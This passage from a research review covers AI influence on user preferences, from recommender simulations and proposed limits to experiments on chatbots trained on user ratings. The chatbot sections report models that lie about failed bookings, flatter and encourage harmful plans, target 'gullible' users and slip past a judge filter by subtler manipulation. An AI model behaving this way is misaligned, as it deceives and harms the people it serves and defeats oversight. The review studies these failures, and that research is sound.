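The developer doesn't know how preferences change, so a neural network has to learn this from old records of what users saw and chose. The network guesses a user's current preferences from their history, and the choice formula turns the guess into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the choices in the records. The developer can then try out a new recommender on simulated users:

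1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender selects some items.
3. The choice formula produces a simulated choice.
4. The developer adds the items and the choice to the history and starts again.

Running this loop many times shows where preferences tend to go. The old records need to be varied, because the network has to predict responses to sequences of items that no earlier recommender showed.

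### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues have the developer list some preference changes that seem trustworthy, called safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as suspect, instead of trying to define harmful changes. They suggest two candidates for safe shifts. The cruder one is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is natural preference shifts, ideally the changes that would occur if the user knew about all available content and could choose freely from it. No such user exists, so they approximate these shifts by the changes that would occur under random recommendations.

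The distance between the preferences that a policy π produces and the safe ones is

D = sum over steps t of the average of (x_t·θ_t under π − x_t·θ_t under the safe shift)

where x_t is the item the user picks under π. The formula takes the items that the user chose and asks how much less they would have been worth to someone whose preferences had changed safely. For the sensational feed in the worked example, D is 75 − 30, or 45 clicks.

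D can be negative, and it doesn't measure preference changes that leave the value of the chosen items the same, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. For example, a user who watches only cooking videos could change their politics completely while D stayed at zero.

The penalized recommender maximizes a weighted sum of engagement evaluated under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones and their natural ones. This is the same as maximizing engagement minus a penalty on D, since subtracting a fraction of the gap between two scores moves weight from one score to the other. In the worked example, if natural and initial tastes are the same and their combined weight relative to current taste is w, the sensational feed scores 75 + 30w and the varied feed scores 50 + 50w. The penalty therefore prevents the change of taste only if w is above 1.25.

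### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. The users followed a model from economics in which people drift toward preferences that the content they expect to see will satisfy. The researchers also made users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle, especially around 270°. A recommender earns more from consistent users, so the simulation included the incentive Russell described to make people predictable.

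Reinforcement learning without a penalty concentrated users' preferences in one narrow region. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

The table gives average totals per session for recommenders trained and scored with full access to the simulated users' real preferences, which the researchers call oracle training and evaluation. The penalized versions weighted the three measures equally.

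| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning gets the most engagement from users once their preferences have shifted, but its recommendations score below zero when judged by the users' initial or natural preferences. Penalizing preference shifts raises both of those scores a lot but lowers current engagement by 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic recommender gets. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

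The penalized system was trained to maximize the combined score, so the rise in that score from 6.33 to 16.05 mostly shows that the training worked. Plots of the preferences themselves are better evidence, because they show that the preferences stayed much closer to the initial and natural ones.

A real developer would have only the learned network. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders inside it, the penalized one had a true combined score of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network estimated these scores at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalized recommender, which changed users most, more than twice its true score. An error in that direction is worrying in a safety check.

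The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and they gave the method the correct choice formula in most tests. A somewhat wrong formula made little difference to the method's predictions. The researchers expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change, and learning this could take much more data.

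Like other penalties on preference change, this one can give a recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences from changing, because the recommender scores well by their initial preferences only if they keep choosing what they liked at the start.

### Four stricter objectives

A large enough gain in engagement can outweigh a penalty on influence. In their later work on DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare four objectives that instead restrict whose judgment counts or which policies a system may use. As before, R_θ is the score that a person in preference state θ gives to a step.

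The *natural shifts* objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system:

sum over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

If a person would have had a 30% chance of developing a new taste by a given step without the system's influence, that taste gets 30% of the weight at that step. This avoids tying the system permanently to the person's initial preferences, but the system can still change people. Derek, the reluctant poet, would stay ambitious if left alone, so only his ambitious preferences count, and the assistant pushes him into a life he will hate.

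The *constrained real-time* objective scores each step by the person's actual preferences at the time, but only allows policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

The system may do whatever pleases people as long as their preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This constraint rules out bad influence by definition, but it also rules out nearly everything else. In most of the examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

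The *privileged* objective maximizes the sum of R_θ* for one chosen preference state θ*, such as that of a well-informed and calm version of the person. Someone has to choose θ*, and a simple rule such as "trust the earlier self" protects Bob from conspiracy theories but leads Derek to pursue poetry.

*ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, starts from a different question. It permits a policy π only if every reachable self prefers it to inaction:

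EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total of R_θ. They call such policies unambiguously desirable (UD). Among these, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other permitted policy is better for some self and worse for none.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Trusting news reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Never nudges her |
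| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows honest news | Never nudges her |
| Privileged, original self | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Never nudges her |
| Privileged, changed self | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows honest news | Nudges her |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows honest news | Never nudges her |

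ParetoUD does allow some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor to take up either career.

Such agreement is rare, partly because it must include every reachable self, even those the system never brings about. Suppose a tutoring app could humiliate its students until they hated every math lesson. Even if the app never does this, the math-hating self is reachable and would prefer inaction to lessons, so ParetoUD rules out ordinary tutoring. ParetoUD therefore allows less help from systems that have more ways to damage people.

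ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks bad. According to Carroll and colleagues, it leads the assistant to make Charlie anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units of water a day. The anxious Charlie also prefers two units to one, so no self objects. Each self judges only how much Charlie drinks, so none can object to his having become anxious.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that these objectives and the others they consider all either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that they often permit nothing. This conclusion is based on a handful of invented examples and doesn't prove that no better objective exists. They remain fairly hopeful, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

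### What "without the system" means

All of these rules except the privileged objective compare a policy with inaction. The comparison is natural for a household robot, which can stand still, but it's hard to say what inaction would be for an app that someone opens every day. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they changed users' interests on the simulated news site.

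Suppose a user clicked on 30% of sensational items before joining an app and clicks on 60% after five years of using it. If they quit today, the rate would fall to 50% over the next year. If they had never joined, it would now be 40%. A new version of the recommender would raise it to 65%. That is a shift of 5 points from the current rate, 15 from the rate a year after quitting, 25 from the rate if they had never joined, and 35 from the rate before they joined. A penalty measured from the current rate would also discourage a recommender from bringing the rate back to 40%, so it would preserve the app's existing influence.

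Experiments can measure some of these baselines. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomized study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Their political polarization fell and their reported well-being rose. The study measured the effect of quitting, so a developer can't use it to learn what these people would have been like if they had never joined.

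Kanwal and Tran point out that no intervention is a poor baseline for judging a system if a person is already on a path toward addiction or violence. The person's preferences would then change in unsafe ways without the system, so a system that helps the person has to depart from the baseline.

### Change or noise

People also give inconsistent answers when no system is trying to influence them, which makes real change harder to detect. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this inconsistency in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a question people presumably take seriously.

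The researchers invited people to five online sessions, up to three days apart. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of hypothetical patients who differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled to keep people from recognizing the pairs. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

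On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent on pairs with many tradeoffs. Simple models of the same person's choices, fitted separately to each session, agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

This instability made people harder to predict. Personalized AI models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were less consistent in both their answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were more consistent on both. The AI models' errors also mostly grew as more time passed after training.

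Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers aren't just random noise, because people changed them more on pairs they found difficult and when they took longer to decide. The link with decision time is suggestive, but noise alone would produce more changes on difficult pairs. Under the formula that reward models use, someone whose opinions (θ) never change will still pick the patient they favor less 6% of the time when the other patient leads by 2.75 points, and 20% of the time when the lead is 1.4 points.

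Even a clear trend can be ambiguous. Participants who were more consistent came to rely more heavily on the features they considered most important. If they were working out what they believed, an AI should follow their later answers, but if they were tired, it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

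Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related limit. Imagine a user who tries various options and returns to those that seem to work, but sometimes misjudges the results. They see a good outcome as good with probability u and a bad one as good with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ)

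With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. The user will make the same choices as an unbiased person whose option really does work 60% of the time. A developer who sees only choices therefore can't tell whether a user has found a good option or is overestimating a worse one, however much data they collect.

The proof covers a fixed bias. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can also detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, by making an option fail repeatedly. Biased users keep choosing the option after unbiased users give up on it. In simulations, separating the two groups well took 16 to 27 rounds. The researchers say this would be far too disruptive for real people and that nobody should fabricate outcomes to run such a test.

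Noise is less of a problem for groups. If a developer assigns users at random to two recommenders, both groups will be equally inconsistent, so a difference in their average preferences is evidence that the recommenders caused it. Averaging across users doesn't help enforce a limit on how much a system may change one person's preferences.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so they propose limiting how much. They let π₀ be a baseline policy and d a measure of difference between preference states. At each step t, a system's influence is

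Δ(t) = d(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π₀)

The system may use a policy only if it meets two conditions:

- The sum of Δ(t) over all steps is at most B, the influence budget.
- Δ(t) is at most δ at every single step.

Limiting how far preferences may shift loosens the constrained real-time objective. Average preferences may depart from how they would develop under the baseline, but only within a set budget. A budget of zero allows no departure.

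Kanwal and Tran's formulas don't fully do what they intend. They introduce δ as a limit on how quickly preferences may shift, but it limits the gap from the baseline, so preferences could jump by the whole allowed amount in one step. Comparing averages can also hide influence. If a feed has an even chance of pushing a moderate user left or right, the average stays in the middle and Δ is zero. Measuring the difference between the full distributions would fix this. Because the budget adds up the gap at every step, even a small lasting change eventually uses up any fixed B, while a large temporary one may not.

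Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch. They haven't tested it, and they leave B, δ, d and the baseline for others to choose.

The proposal combines the influence budget with other limits. For example, a system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, or worsen factual errors that shape their preferences. The person should also endorse what happened when they look back at the end. On its own, this last condition would share the weakness of the final reward objective, since a manipulated person may endorse the manipulation. The influence budget and the rule about factual errors make such manipulation harder.

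### Letting people say how they want to change

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, though in their framework the designers choose them. The term more often means people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) concede that their model can express preferences about preference change only indirectly, because R_θ(s, a, s′) scores what happens in the world but not the change from one θ to the next. They suggest letting reward functions score that change too. For example, if original Charlie could subtract 3 points for being made anxious, the assistant's plan would score −3 instead of 0. Doing nothing scores −1, so ParetoUD would reject the plan.

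This would also help with Bob and Diana, whose examples are mathematically identical. Diana might say in advance that she is happy for a trainer to talk her into exercising, while Bob might say that he never wants an AI to change his political beliefs. The designer would no longer have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable for everyone.

But meta-preferences can change too. Once converted, Bob might say he is glad the system changed his views and want more of it. Following his latest instructions gives the system an incentive to change them, while following his first instructions prevents him from revising them. Alice's standing order against unhealthy food was a meta-preference, and it didn't settle which Alice her assistant should obey. Asking people about their meta-preferences is still likely to be better than guessing, particularly if they answer before they have used a system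 much.

### Education and therapy

The most serious objection to all these limits is that they would block some of the best uses of AI. People go to a tutor or a therapist to change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an AI system in such a role, and the constrained real-time objective would forbid it entirely. Better information also changes what people want. In earlier research by Kanwal and Tran, correcting students' mistaken theories about learning changed what they wanted from their education.

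One reply is to choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. The AI could then change students about as much as a good teacher does. However, d measures only how different two outcomes are, so an AI would use up its budget just as fast by teaching much better than a person as by teaching much worse.

ParetoUD allows any change that every self supports. This might work for a student who wants to learn algebra and is still glad of it afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges, which requires people to approve both before and after. He was responding to a weaker test from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, which requires only that people think they are better off afterwards. A manipulator can pass that test by changing what people think. But requiring approval at both times could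 rule out some therapy. Someone with a gambling addiction may not want to lose the urge to gamble, and their refusal would block treatment even if they would later be grateful for it.

Carroll and colleagues answer that if no action is acceptable to every self, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable for a feed that might convert people to conspiracy theories, but much less so for a system that treats addiction, where doing nothing also harms people.

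A developer could also use these measures as alarms instead of limits. Carroll and colleagues (2022) say that a large departure from safe shifts should prompt further investigation. A good tutor would set off this alarm all the time, and someone would then have to look at what the students had learned.

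## Experiments with language models trained on user feedback

The recommenders in the earlier simulations choose among a few kinds of item, and simple formulas determine how their users respond. A chatbot can write anything, so it has many more ways to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user ratings would lead it to win approval in harmful ways, such as flattery or deception. They call a user gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them in such ways.

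### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Each round of the loop had three steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
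3. The researchers update the chatbot on these examples, and the next round begins with new users.

The update uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the model on single responses labeled good or bad instead of comparisons between two responses. KTO makes the model more likely to produce responses like the good ones and less likely to produce responses like the bad ones.

The conversations took place in four environments, divided into 28 sub-environments on topics such as gambling and hotel reservations. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different starting prompts.

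| Environment | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Rated replies per conversation | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drugs or theft |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | The chatbot tries to book something, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error |
| Action-advice | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | A user asks whether to do something harmful for the first time |
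| Political-questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | A user whose politics are easy to guess asks for the chatbot's opinion |

### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the chatbot caused few problems, though it gave some bad advice in the action-advice setting and tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

In therapy-talk, the chatbot learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. A pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and described it as "just borrowing against your future winnings."

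In the booking-assistance task, the model stopped mentioning the error. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it questioned whether the user should go at all. It also learned to ask for more details as if no error had occurred.

In the action-advice environment, the model left out the risks. For example, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection. The simulator then determined whether the user followed the advice. Users who did had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

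In political-questions, it came to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Williams and colleagues also found that Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful strategies. Harmful behavior emerged in the therapy-talk and political-questions environments even though training there used a one-step horizon, counting only one reply. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much, so the study doesn't establish whether longer horizons make it worse.

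### When only 2% of users are gameable

Every user in these experiments was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, since no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in therapy-talk. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that validated their plans, and the others preferred appropriate advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, much like the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

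Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to be about as harmful to them as when they made up a much larger share, while behaving appropriately with the other 98%. The researchers also wrote two nearly identical records for Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. One record presented him as independent and the other as gullible. The trained chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the harm he was causing, but told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and incompetent.

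A chatbot can have an incentive to single out gameable users even when they are too rare to give it an incentive to validate everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that validating a harmful plan raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are gameable, validating everyone lowers the average rating by 2.88 points, while validating only the gameable users raises it by 0.06. If the chatbot can't tell for certain who is gameable, validating a user's plan raises the expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be gameable.

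In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A company with ten million rated conversations would have 200,000 from a 2% minority.

The chatbot didn't need a label as obvious as "gullible." In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues:

- When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target them faster than it had with the original notes.
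- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell users apart in one-reply conversations but had no trouble with two replies.
- When the two groups had identical opening messages, it had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

This is the study's most important result for the theory, because it shows a trained policy that depends on evidence about each person's θ. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender similarly inferred which way a user leaned at the start of a session. In both cases, an average over all users could hide the effects on a few of them. Training on paid annotators' ratings is safer in this respect, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer and so can exploit only weaknesses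 that annotators share.

### Which behaviors change preferences?

The trained chatbots did harmful things to get better ratings, but only some of those things involve influencing preferences:

| Mechanism | Example | What happens to θ |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what a person wants | Talking a user out of a trip, or an undecided user into skipping medication | The user's wants change |
| Changing what a person believes | Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | The user's beliefs change |
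| Hiding facts | Not mentioning the error or the risks | The user keeps a mistaken or incomplete belief |
| Agreeing with what a person already wants | Encouraging a drug user who wants permission, or endorsing a user's politics | Nothing needs to change |

The categories overlap, since leaving out the risks of a drug can also make someone want to try it. The distinction still matters for prevention, because showing users the booking tool's error message would stop the chatbot from lying about it but wouldn't help someone who wants encouragement to gamble.

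The 2% result belongs mainly in the last row. The simulated users in therapy-talk already wanted validation when the conversation began, and each conversation ended after one reply. If the researchers retrained the chatbot with θ held fixed, it would probably learn nearly the same policy. The result is good evidence that the chatbot targets existing harmful preferences, but weak evidence that it changes preferences.

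The action-advice setting comes closest to the concern that a system will influence the preferences it optimizes. Its users start out undecided, the chatbot's reply makes them more likely to act, and users who act give higher ratings later. Talking users out of bookings is another fairly clear case. In both, the simulated user responds differently after the chatbot has influenced them, but the conversations are too short to show a lasting change in preferences.

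Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" partly because they felt that "tampering" suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. In their view, the chatbots mostly exploited flaws in how users give feedback rather than changing the users' reward functions, although the mathematics is consistent with either description.

The researchers also asked trained chatbots to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. A few wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness. More often, they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, in one case even when the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Training had never directly rewarded this reasoning. The scratchpads are weak evidence of what caused the behavior, because the prompt pushed the chatbots hard to explain their motives. They do suggest that a chatbot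 can act on an incentive to exploit users without writing down a plan to do so.

### Mixing in safety data

As a possible remedy, Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. This reduced harmful behavior only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. One test measures how much a chatbot's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when, for example, the user claims to have written it. A third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. These are the scores in the 2025 conference version of Williams and colleagues' paper, with higher numbers being worse:

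| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

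The tests showed a modest change in the chatbots trained on therapy-talk and political-questions. They did not flag the booking chatbot that lied or the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users, and the action-advice chatbot scored as safer than the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with safety data scored better than the original on all three tests, although it still encouraged harmful behavior.

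The tests probably missed the targeting because their prompts contain no sign that the user is gameable. Replying to a comment on the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would look much worse if the prompts included one. A developer who knew which sign to include could test for this, but the sign would be hard to guess when a chatbot responds to something like the user's favorite color.

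### Filtering with a judge model

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. To identify them, they tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In some versions, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version solved the problem, and the benefits of the best ones didn't add up when combined.

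In therapy-talk and political-questions, the chatbot became harmful even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations. By the end of training in therapy-talk, the judge was removing nearly every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the chatbot extrapolated from mild cases. Suppose the judge removes everything above 2 on the harm scale, and gameable users prefer replies at 1.9 to replies at 1.2. Training on the remaining conversations still moves the chatbot toward more harmful replies, including ones the judge would have removed. A developer would therefore have to check whether slightly more harmful replies consistently get better ratings, even if every reply in the data is acceptable.

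In the booking-assistance and action-advice tasks, the judge often failed to recognize the harm. This happened in booking-assistance even though the judge's input included the failed booking and its instructions explained that hiding the error from the user was deceptive. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. When a user wondered whether reading subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the chatbot agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film first.

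With the filter, the chatbot talked users out of making a booking instead of lying that it had made one. This is closer to influencing preferences, because it changes what the user wants rather than giving them a false belief. Users will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but they may never notice that a chatbot talked them out of making one. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, since the behavior can return in a subtler form as long as the incentive remains.

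### How realistic is the feedback?

One objection to these experiments is that no real people gave the ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who follow harmful advice have a good time. But they say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that it could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback that can be gamed. Some people like replies that support their biases, and others rate an answer before its harm becomes apparent. Users also can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few may deliberately reward bad behavior.

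The experiment is a good reply to the objection that most people wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging drug use, but it is less convincing about how easily a chatbot would learn to target the people who would. The researchers wrote the clues that identified gameable users and collected a rating for every reply. Most real users rarely rate anything, and their ratings depend on many things besides validation, so the signal from a small group would be much harder to find. The same small model also usually served as both chatbot and rater, so training may have exploited the model's quirks as well as the human weaknesses it was imitating.

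Studies with people provide some evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators on factual and coding questions, which supports the part of the argument about false beliefs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports the part about validation. It found that users prefer sycophancy and that sycophancy increases their trust in the model. Neither study shows that a chatbot trained on real ratings would learn to pick out a vulnerable minority.

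### Larger models and a different training method

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the environments and trained 11 chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each environment, half of the users were gameable. The researchers measured exploitation as the gap in harmfulness between replies to gameable users and replies to other users.

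In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between model size and exploitation. Larger models exploited these users more in action-advice and political-questions, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. Larger models became safer only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style that showed which users wanted validation. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a note that a user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle clues. This fits a result from Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to target users by favorite color faster than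 by gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful.

The protection in therapy-talk came from safety training, not size alone. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. A chatbot's behavior before training on user feedback didn't predict how much it would exploit users afterward. Three of the Qwen chatbots started with no gap, and one of them later exploited users more than two smaller models did. Most standard safety tests didn't predict exploitation either. A sycophancy test predicted it well in action-advice but not in therapy-talk.

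Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to emerge with any training method because they considered imperfect feedback its root cause. Eshuijs and colleagues' results suggest that the method matters a good deal. In the original study, as they describe it, KTO learned from the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations with different users, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which in their setup compared five replies to the same user. GRPO can reinforce only what the chatbot already writes fairly often, and safety training makes harmful replies rare.

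In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to exploit gameable users can exist even if some chatbots don't act on it. In therapy-talk, larger chatbots often earned high ratings by safer means, such as asking the user a question. But each run used only 600 prompts, so it isn't clear whether longer training would have led these chatbots to exploit users too.

Eshuijs and colleagues also simulated their users. Ratings from three human annotators broadly matched those of the model that measured harm, although the model rated the advice as less harmful than they did. The ratings used for training are harder to trust, because they matched poorly with those of a second language model given the same task. It is still unknown whether the results hold for feedback from real users or for the largest current models.

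### Effects beyond the targeted users

Training on a biased minority may also change a chatbot's behavior more generally. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated conversations with both benign and biased users and trained an assistant on the results. Having 10% biased users was enough to make the assistant noticeably less honest. They tested honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, for example by telling customers that a product is safe after learning that it isn't. Williams and colleagues also saw some spillover. Their action-advice chatbot consistently lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them.

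*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extends the study of deception to distortive and coercive persuasion. It also distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model makes something up without knowing it is false. The booking chatbot had just received an error message, so its false confirmations look more like deception.

Sycophancy can also arise without user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it mainly to the early stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example responses. A chatbot may therefore learn to flatter users before anyone rates its answers. Comparing the same chatbot before and after feedback training helps separate these causes. In the political-questions experiment, for example, the chatbot was already sycophantic, and training on ratings made it more so.

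## What deployed recommenders and chatbots show

Experiments on real feeds and chatbots can show how people respond to these systems, which researchers have to assume when they simulate users. Several large experiments appeared in 2025 and 2026. They give good evidence that the systems can change people, much weaker evidence that people changed in this way click more or give higher ratings, and hardly any evidence that training selected a system because it changed them.

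### Feeds and political opinions

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm off as well as on:

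| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 SD | No significant change |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | Up 0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Share of users following a conservative account | Up 3.7 points | No significant change |
| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

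SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. A rise of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after they switched it off. This may explain why academics working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. If an algorithmic feed changes people early on and the change lasts, an experiment that only switches the feed off won't detect the change.

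The platforms may also differ. The people who switched the algorithm on were unusual, because they had been using the chronological feed even though the algorithmic one was the default.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the feed algorithms of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, in which a browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts. The changes included promoting compassionate posts and adding reliable news.

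Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the two parties' supporters by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in recent decades. In a ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues had narrowed the gap by 2.1 points by moving polarizing posts down the feed. The six-month experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, so changing all of a person's feeds could have a larger effect.

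### Chatbots that try to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on UK policies in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

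Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month.

Chatbots may be much less persuasive in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

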